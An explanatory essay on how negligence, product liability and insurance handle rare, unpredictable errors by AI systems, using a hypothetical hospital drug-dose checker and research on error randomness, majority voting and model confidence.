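# Liability and insurance for rare, unpredictable AI errors

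## How law and insurance decide who pays for an accident

When one party's activity injures another, liability law determines whether the injured person can make someone else pay, and insurance determines whose money is ultimately used. Lawyers and insurers mostly deal with accidents whose causes people can find afterwards, such as a worn brake, a driver looking at a phone, or a surgeon who misread a chart. Some AI systems cause accidents that are harder to handle, because they almost always give the right answer but occasionally give a wrong one in cases nobody could have identified beforehand.

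In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system checks every drug order before the pharmacy fills it. The system compares the dose with the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and holds any order it judges unsafe. It checks about a million orders a year and has caught thousands of errors. Hospital policy tells doctors to rely on it to catch patients for whom the usual dose is too high. Following this policy, a doctor orders the usual dose of a heart drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing, which makes that dose lethal. The system has stopped hundreds of similar orders, but it passes this one. A nurse gives the drug, and the patient dies. The developer's engineers spend weeks examining the logs and find no bug and nothing that distinguishes this order from the ones the system stopped.

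If the law does nothing, the family bears the loss. They can try to shift it to the doctor, the hospital or the company that built the system, and each of them may be insured.

### What the family must prove

Their claim would fall under tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm outside of contract. Most of the examples here come from the United States, where tort law is mainly state law and judges made most of it case by case. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law recognises.

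The family can easily prove two of these. The death is an injury, and the hospital and the doctor owe their patient a duty. A doctor's duty is stricter than a motorist's because doctors must meet their profession's prevailing standard of care.

To prove causation, the family must show that the patient would have lived but for the breach, and that the link between the breach and the death was direct enough for the law to count it. Defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. Lawyers call this foreseeability, which is different from being able to forecast the particular error.

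The claim may fail on breach. The family has to name something that a careful hospital or developer would have done and this one did not. The wrong answer alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a system that errs once in ten million orders may be the work of very careful people. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the proof-of-breach problem. His examples are flagrant, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and he expects that in such cases the victim's lawyers will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He worries that the cost of the search lowers what victims can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing at all. The dose case looks worse for the family than his examples do, because the engineers have already searched and there was nothing to find.

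### How much care is enough

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), in which the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, had been careless in looking after it. The barge broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barge broke loose.

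Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because keeping someone aboard during working hours would have been a small burden, given the heavy wartime traffic in the harbour.

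The same calculation can be applied to the hospital, with invented figures. Suppose the system passes a lethal dose once in ten million orders. At a million orders a year, that is roughly a one-in-ten chance of a death each year. If the harm is $10 million, *P* × *L* is $1 million a year. The obvious precaution is to have a pharmacist reread every order, which at $3 an order costs $3 million a year. That is more than the expected harm it could prevent, even if the pharmacists never missed an error. Under Hand's test the hospital was not negligent in omitting this check, so the family's negligence claim fails.

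Hand pointed out that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, so a barge owner knew roughly when an attendant mattered most. The hospital knows that one order in ten million will go wrong, but not when an error is more likely.

Suppose someone discovers that four in five of the lethal errors fall among 50,000 orders a year of a recognisable kind, such as those for patients on ten or more medicines. Having a pharmacist read just those orders costs $150,000 and prevents $800,000 of expected harm. A hospital that skips this check is negligent, even though the system errs exactly as often as before, because knowing which orders to check has made the precaution cheap.

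Courts seldom have figures like these. A commentary that the legal publisher Justia prints alongside Hand's opinion calls the formula somewhat misleading, because people can evaluate each of the three quantities in many different ways. AI may be an exception, since a developer with enough orders on record can estimate *P* far better than anyone could for a barge, even without knowing which order will go wrong next.

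### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays whether or not it took care, so the family would not have to prove breach. Courts apply this rule mainly to certain especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and to defective products.

In the simplest economic model, strict liability makes people no more careful than negligence does. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an encyclopedia article by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, sets out the model. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A strictly liable injurer pays both terms and so picks the *x* that minimizes the sum. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at that same *x*, the injurer meets it exactly, because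 spending less would bring liability and spending more would bring no further benefit. In the dose case, a strictly liable hospital would still decline to spend $3 million a year to avoid $1 million of expected damages, and would pay the family instead.

The two rules differ in who bears the loss from accidents that are not worth preventing, which is the victim under negligence and the injurer under strict liability. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and how much care the defendant took, which is hard when a system's own engineers cannot explain what it did. *Liability Rules in Principle*, a tort primer, points out that under negligence a maker whose defect rate is low enough to count as careful has no incentive to weigh the remaining injuries when deciding how many units to produce. Such a developer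 would be no more liable for the dose-checker's remaining errors after selling it to a thousand hospitals than after selling it to one.

Product liability is the form of strict liability that matters most for a developer. Someone hurt by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving negligence, but does have to prove the defect. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, distinguished three kinds of defect in 1998, in a text reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook:

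- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The hospital might have received a corrupted copy of the software.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. Perhaps the developer could have added a fixed ceiling on doses of dangerous drugs.
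- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Perhaps the developer knew that the system was weak on kidney patients and kept quiet about it.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. The other two kinds of defect are defined by what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings back much of the negligence standard. It is unclear which of the three, if any, describes a single wrong answer from an otherwise sound system. It is also unsettled whether these rules apply to software at all. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

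### Developer, deployer or doctor

The family could sue the developer that built the system, the hospital that deployed it, or the doctor who used it. If the doctor or the nurse was negligent, the hospital may have to pay for that too, because an employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work.

When an AI system causes harm because it isn't good enough at its task, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect liability to fall generally on developers and providers. They expect users to be liable only if they knew or should have known the system's limits and used it in an unreasonably dangerous way. But in American medicine, the care provider is still the liable party in most states when an AI tool is involved, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who was interviewed for *The liability battle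 over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents.

Contracts can affect who pays as much as legal doctrine does. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that, after a death in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In October 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which set in advance which side of a contract covers the other's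 losses.

In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It is lobbying for its members, but it also offers the principle that responsibility should go to the party best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. In the dose case, nobody understood the risk of that particular order. The developer comes closest to meeting the standard because it may be able to look for patterns in errors across many hospitals, which a doctor with one patient cannot do.

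### What the insurer does

When a defendant loses, its insurer often pays the damages. Under a liability insurance policy, the insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to others, in return for a regular premium. The policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss the insurer will not pay for. Underwriting is deciding whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms.

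For the hospital above, which has a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $10 million loss, an insurer breaks even at an annual premium of $1 million, before expenses and profit. If the policy has a $4 million limit, the break-even premium drops to $400,000, but the hospital must pay the other $6 million itself when the patient dies. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the hospital must pay the full $10 million.

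Insurance creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for the accident. Suppose the hospital has full cover for a flat premium of $1 million a year. The targeted pharmacist check would cost the hospital $150,000, but the insurer would get all $800,000 of the savings, so the hospital has no financial reason to do the check. Shavell notes that fear of this problem delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and that the Soviet Union did not allow it.

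The remedy depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is. If it can, it can charge lower premiums for greater care, which gives the policyholder the same reason to be careful as if it had no insurance. If it can't, policies typically cover only part of the loss so that the policyholder still has some reason to avoid it, and care tends to end up somewhat below the ideal. Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab, are hopeful about the first approach and propose tying premiums to safety standards and certification. That seems easiest for precautions an underwriter can check from outside, such as having a second pharmacist read the orders. It is much harder to check whether a developer has looked hard for the conditions under which its system fails.

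Insurance also matters because some defendants cannot pay. A small software company may owe far more than it owns, in which case the people harmed are not fully compensated and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to be careful. The American Medical Association wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and some companies are already buying it. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, according to Tanner.

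### What the payment is for

Making someone pay serves two main aims. One is compensation: the family gets money. The other is deterrence, since people who expect to pay for harm try to avoid causing it. (Punishment is a third aim, mostly for outrageous conduct.)

Compensation alone would be a poor reason to keep the liability system. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance that pays victims directly would compensate them far more cheaply. Shavell concludes that the case for liability must rest largely on the incentives it creates. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* presents this economic view alongside another, that tort law exists to vindicate people who have been wronged. Scholars who hold the second view would not accept that cost alone settles the matter, but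 they still have reason to care how the prospect of paying affects what hospitals and developers do.

Deterrence aims at the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. For the dose-checker, there are two candidates. The developer could halve the error rate, so that the hospital expects a death every twenty years instead of every ten, but the remaining errors would be just as impossible to predict. Or the developer could leave the error rate alone and find the 50,000 orders a year where most of the errors fall, so that the system flags them for a pharmacist. If the pharmacists catch every flagged error, the hospital expects a death every fifty years. It is far from clear which precaution liability and insurance would give the developer more financial reason to take.

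## What makes an error rare, random or predictable

Reducing a system's errors and finding out where they occur are separate tasks, although everyday words such as "reliable" cover both. Four properties of errors need separate names, and the dose-checker, which passes a lethal order about once in ten million, can illustrate each.

- The error rate is the share of cases the system gets wrong, whichever cases they are. To measure it, someone has to grade a large sample of answers.
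- Randomness concerns repeated runs of a single case. Suppose the engineers put the dead patient's order through the system a hundred times. If it passes the order on three runs and holds it on ninety-seven, the error was random. If it passes the order every time, the error was not random at all.
- An error is predictable if someone could have picked out the case beforehand as likely to go wrong. Perhaps the system errs mostly on patients who take ten or more medicines, and the pharmacists know this.
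- Aggregate predictability is a stable, known error rate over many cases. A developer whose system runs in a thousand such hospitals expects about 100 lethal errors a year. If the errors are independent of one another, the yearly count will usually fall between 80 and 120, though nobody can name the patients.

A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can still fail on inputs that nobody can identify in advance. Suppose the dose-checker is a fixed formula with billions of numbers in it, and it approves the fatal order every time the engineers replay it. Before the death, the hospital could have learned that the system would fail on this order only by having an expert check the answer, which is the work it bought the system to avoid. Adding the order to a list of known failures does little for the next patient, whose order will be different. Conversely,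 a system can make random errors in cases the hospital can easily pick out, for example if its answers vary from run to run only on handwritten orders.

Predictability also depends on what people know, as the 50,000 risky orders showed. People often call an error unpredictable only because nobody has found the pattern yet, and from outside it is hard to tell whether a pattern exists.

Predicting errors in aggregate also takes work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or software tools called, as well as a count of failures, and that people rarely record exposure for AI. They add that evidence about one configuration may no longer apply when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. A single hospital would see one lethal error from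 the dose-checker every ten years, on average, and would probably replace the software several times in that period.

### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the random part directly. Working largely through a fellowship programme at the AI developer Anthropic, they generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

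error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. They then define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

Take an order that the dose-checker ought to hold, and score a hold as 1 and a pass as 0. If the system passes the order on 1% of runs, its average answer is 0.99. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so error-incoherence is 99%. If it passes the order on every run, the squared bias is 1, the variance is zero and so is error-incoherence. (Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the split designed for probabilities, but they got similar results with squared errors.)

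The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same question and found more variance among those with longer-than-median reasoning, although accuracy was about the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one can. In that case the pattern would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

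The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became less random, while on the hardest questions the random share stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. The LessWrong writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments the random share fell or stayed flat with size, and that the paper's abstract stressed the exceptions. RobertM also objected to the original term, "incoherence", because a nearly perfect model scores as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. The measure is the proportion of error that is random, so it can be high at any error rate. A co-author agreed that the term had caused confusion and promised a revision, and the paper now uses the narrower "error-incoherence".

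A later experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem with reasoning mode on and then off, changing nothing else, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%.

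The two findings can both be true. Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, whereas Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning and looks only at wrong answers. A model that reasons may make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of those it does make, even if its errors vary more when it reasons longest. Repeated errors are a bigger problem for a hospital because running the system again doesn't expose them.

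### What running the system again can fix

Random errors can be very cheap to cut. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers, errs on 1% of runs whatever the case, and errs independently from one run to the next. The user runs it three times and takes the majority answer. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the runs are wrong, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

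or about 0.03%. Two extra runs have removed 97% of the errors, and computing time usually costs far less than a pharmacist's.

This depends on every case being equally risky. Suppose instead that the system errs half the time on 2% of cases and never on the others. A single run still errs 1% of the time, and so does the majority of three independent runs, because each run is as likely to be wrong as right on the difficult cases. But the three runs disagree on three-quarters of those cases. If a person reviews every disagreement and gets it right, that person reads 1.5% of all cases and the error rate falls to 0.25%. In this example, re-running makes most of the random errors predictable, which helps more than taking the majority answer.

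Neither method helps if the system is wrong on 1% of cases every time. The runs agree, and the vote confirms the error. Most real systems lie somewhere in between, and a formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a sense of how quickly the benefit shrinks. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* runs are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

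independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6. The same correlation would leave the three-run vote above with an error rate somewhere between 0.3% and 0.9%, at least ten times the figure for independent runs. The study also tried telling each run to use a different problem-solving strategy, in the hope of making the errors less alike, and this didn't help.

Some models give almost the same answers every time, so repeated runs can correct few of their errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. Five runs did no better than one for the groups of voters it represented worst. Taking the majority answer across runs can even lower accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority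 answer from three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single call. This happened because, on the questions it got wrong, two or more runs tended to misread the video in the same way.

Different models also share errors, which limits the benefit of polling them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error in small models that made order-of-magnitude estimates. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining error was practically uncorrelated between runs, so averaging would remove it. The average errors had a correlation of at least 0.6 between models, and extra runs would not reduce them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models.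 The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

More accurate models also err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs in one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows that the share of cases on which every model fails limits how accurate any vote among them can be. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about twice what Chen's statistical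 models predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

Voting also requires that nothing irreversible happens between runs. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several runs of o4-mini cut the variance in proportion to the number of runs, as expected from theory, but they note that this is often impractical for a system that acts in the world. A hospital can run the dose-checker three times before the nurse gives the drug, but an AI agent can't use voting to correct a payment it has already sent.

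### Confidence as a warning

If re-running a system doesn't reveal an error, the system might still give a warning by attaching lower confidence to the answers that turn out wrong. This depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

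A system can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong, and the reverse is also possible. If the dose-checker attached a confidence of 99.99999% to every order, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the number wouldn't help a pharmacist decide which orders to reread. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found nearly the opposite when they gave 87 open mathematical conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model's stated chance of success averaged 62% and it resolved only 10%, but it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved, so the ranking was still useful.

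The broadest measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models as agents, meaning that the models used software tools to complete tasks over many steps:

- OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

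Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds and changed bookings, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys others had verified. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words. The results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as hardware rounding and server load. After each task, the agent had to rate its own confidence.

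Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The τ-bench improvement is based on few failures, because the benchmark supplied only 26 tasks. The leaderboard on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, shows that an accurate agent can still have poor discrimination. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence was almost useless for picking out failures. Another agent succeeded on 74.6% and had the highest discrimination score, 0.75.

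Newer models' confidence is a better guide to their errors on some tasks than on others. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that several models added in July 2026 were much better calibrated than most of those tested in June, and that the best of them separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than any June model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), by contrast, models from six developers stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna gave 65% of its decisions a confidence of at least 0.9, and that these included 47% of its errors. Reviewing every decision below 0.9 would therefore mean checking about a third of the decisions to find about half of the errors.

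A system can also be wrong most of the time and still warn users by stating low confidence in its wrong answers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on only 16.9% of the public texts, but just 0.4% of all its answers were mistakes made with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The figure was above 3% for Google's Gemini Carbon and Argon.

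### Two systems compared

According to Rabanser and colleagues, safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

Two AI systems each handle 100,000 cases a year. Every error that gets through costs $50,000. A human review costs $50 and catches the error if there is one. System A makes 100 errors a year, but it flags 2,000 cases as doubtful, and 90 of the errors are among them. System B makes 50 errors and flags nothing. It makes the same errors on every run, so re-running it doesn't reveal them.

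| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 100 | 50 |
| Cases reviewed | 2,000 | 0 |
| Cost of review | $100,000 | $0 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of those errors | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $2,500,000 |

System A makes twice as many errors as System B but costs society less than a quarter as much, because its flagged cases are worth reviewing. Spending $50 on a review to avoid a $50,000 loss makes sense only where the chance of an error is above 0.1%. That chance is 4.5% among System A's flagged cases, but only 0.05% in every System B case. Reviewing all of System B's cases would cost $5 million to prevent $2.5 million of harm, so nobody reviews them. Without flags, System B's developer would have to reduce its errors from 50 a year to 12 to match System A's cost to society.

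System B repeats its errors, which matters because if they were independent from run to run and equally likely in every case, taking the majority answer from three runs would leave about one error every thirteen years.

The result depends more on the reviewers than on the quality of System A's flags. System A would still be slightly cheaper if its flags covered only 53 of the 100 errors, or if they marked nearly 40,000 cases instead of 2,000. But if reviewers caught only half of the flagged errors, 55 errors would get through and System A would cost $2.85 million, which is more than System B. Reviewers could miss that many because people who see 21 sound cases for every bad one may well start to skim.

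System A's flag is also better than most of the real ones above. It would score about 0.94 on the discrimination scale, counting ties as half, compared with 0.75 for the best agent on the Princeton leaderboard. Real signals can score that high on particular tasks. Althoubi found that the length of a model's output alone scored 0.965 on one benchmark. But a combination of six such signals, trained on one set of mathematics problems, brought no gain when Althoubi used it to choose answers on other benchmarks. A hospital therefore probably couldn't buy a flag like System A's ready-made. Someone would have to look for the pattern in that system's errors on the kind of case the hospital handles.

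Buyers already face a version of this choice between real systems. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of public rankings, includes a test of factual knowledge on which Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. In an earlier edition, from September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first on that measure with a rate of 1%, presumably because it declined to answer most of what it didn't know. The drawback of such caution is that somebody has to handle the cases the system declines.

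On these figures, 100 errors a year with no flags cost $5 million. The developer could halve the errors, which would save $2.5 million a year, or find the 2,000 cases where most of them fall, which would save $4.4 million.

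## Whether an unpredictable error can be foreseeable in negligence law

When a family sues over an error like the one in the dose case, the developer has an obvious defence:

1. Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen.
2. Nobody could have foreseen this error.
3. So nobody is liable for it.

The first premise is roughly correct. The second is true if "this error" means the approval of a particular order for a particular patient, but false if it means a lethal order getting past the dose-checker at some point. Much of the legal dispute is about which description courts should use. A defendant who loses that argument may still win the case, because the family also has to show that somebody was careless.

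### Where foreseeability comes in

American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause (whether the breach and the injury are closely enough linked). *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews how they do so.

The judge decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and a judge who finds no duty can end a case against an AI developer before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care generally, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin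 no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states still do, and most of their courts examine whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable.

Juries usually decide whether a defendant breached the duty of care. They weigh the risk against the burden of precautions, as Learned Hand did, and consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. They don't need to find that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same risk.

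To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was the same general kind of harm that the careless conduct risked. Abungu writes that a claim may fail at this step if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. But the courts found the harm foreseeable both in the case cited for this point and in another cited for victims outside the zone of risk. In one of these cases, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

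### How generally to describe the harm

A 1949 case before Mississippi's highest court involved a young man who was killed while cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but the court held the employer liable. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the employer should have prevented this kind of accident, a gasoline explosion, however it came about.

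The dose case fits this pattern well. A patient's death from an overdose is the harm anyone would expect from a dose-checker that sometimes errs. The cause inside the software, which the engineers never found, corresponds to the rat.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the defence on the same principle. Only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and current systems perform specific tasks whose failures are easy to name, such as a wrong analysis or a collision. Herbosch suspects that people who see a special problem here assume that new technology requires new law. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise says that AI has not displaced doctrines such as foreseeability and proximate cause. Abungu reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable under proximate cause if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.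 Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, warns that calling AI "unpredictable" can mislead people about whether existing liability rules work. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to the harm.

No rule sets how generally the harm must be described, and a vague enough description ("somebody may get hurt") would make every accident foreseeable. The law professor Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car programmed to save fuel and to experiment with ways of doing so. It learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage. The household dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, which the designers had not foreseen, though they had foreseen crashes.

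Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers it unrealistic that a single-purpose tool would do something unrelated to its task. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move in the board game Go so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. This argument is less reassuring for the general-purpose models that companies now sell as agents, since the same model may write software, answer customers and do research. Selbst anticipated this, and suggested that if a system is known to be capable of almost anything, courts might treat a wider range of harm as foreseeable.

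### The gap that remains

Some scholars think AI defeats foreseeability outright. Curtis Karnow, who wrote about AI liability in the 1990s, argued that robots and their surroundings interact in such complex ways that neither the robots' actions nor the resulting harm is legally foreseeable. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't. The rat case is a good answer to both arguments for a narrow tool like the dose-checker.

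Selbst makes a different argument, which the rat case doesn't rebut. Selbst agrees with Herbosch that when people use AI to help them make decisions, the kind of harm, the risk and the likely victims are all foreseeable, but sees a problem with breach. Suppose an AI tool reports a rare disease that the doctor had missed. The tool is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, so the doctor can't tell its mistakes from its discoveries. She can be careless in deciding whether to use it, but if using it was reasonable, it can't be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. A court that held her liable anyway would in effect be applying strict liability. Selbst expects courts to prefer no liability, and therefore treats these errors as unforeseeable in practice.

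In Selbst's example, a hospital misdiagnoses 10% of cancer screenings, and an AI tool reduces this to 5%. Because machines and people make different mistakes, the doctors would probably have correctly diagnosed most of the patients the tool misdiagnoses. The tool harms fewer people overall, but those it does harm can't recover damages from a doctor, because no doctor was careless.

Lawyers who file court documents containing cases that an AI system invented are in a weaker position. Some lawyers punished by courts for this pleaded that the system was a black box. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents. Errors are just as foreseeable in the dose case, but the precaution is more burdensome. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, whereas having a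 pharmacist reread every order costs three times the harm it could prevent.

Herbosch replies to Selbst that liability doesn't require knowing exactly how a system will fail. Developers can warn the businesses that use their systems, explain how to use them reliably and keep accurate logs of performance. Herbosch also considers a system that can explain its outputs inherently more reasonable than one that can't, because people can supervise it better. A developer that neglects these duties may be liable. But even if the dose-checker's developer has done all of this, a nurse warned that the system sometimes errs still doesn't know which order to doubt, so Selbst's problem remains.

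Selbst sees two possible solutions, both of which make errors more predictable. The first is experience. Clinicians at Duke University's hospitals developed new intuitions about a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after using it for some time. If users learn which cases a tool gets wrong, trusting it in those cases becomes careless. The second is to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect. Researchers found that one such model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because these patients noticed their symptoms sooner and got emergency treatment. A doctor who saw that link would know to overrule the model, and failing to do so could be malpractice. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, a doctor would not have known whether to believe it.

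### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that developers shouldn't benefit from unpredictability they chose to create. Engineers simplify a problem by specifying what goes into a component and what should come out, and ignoring the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for instance, doesn't consider where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices". Developers of deep learning systems choose to specify a goal and let training find the rules, when they could have used hand-written rules or simple decision trees. This choice usually makes the system more accurate but harder to explain or predict.

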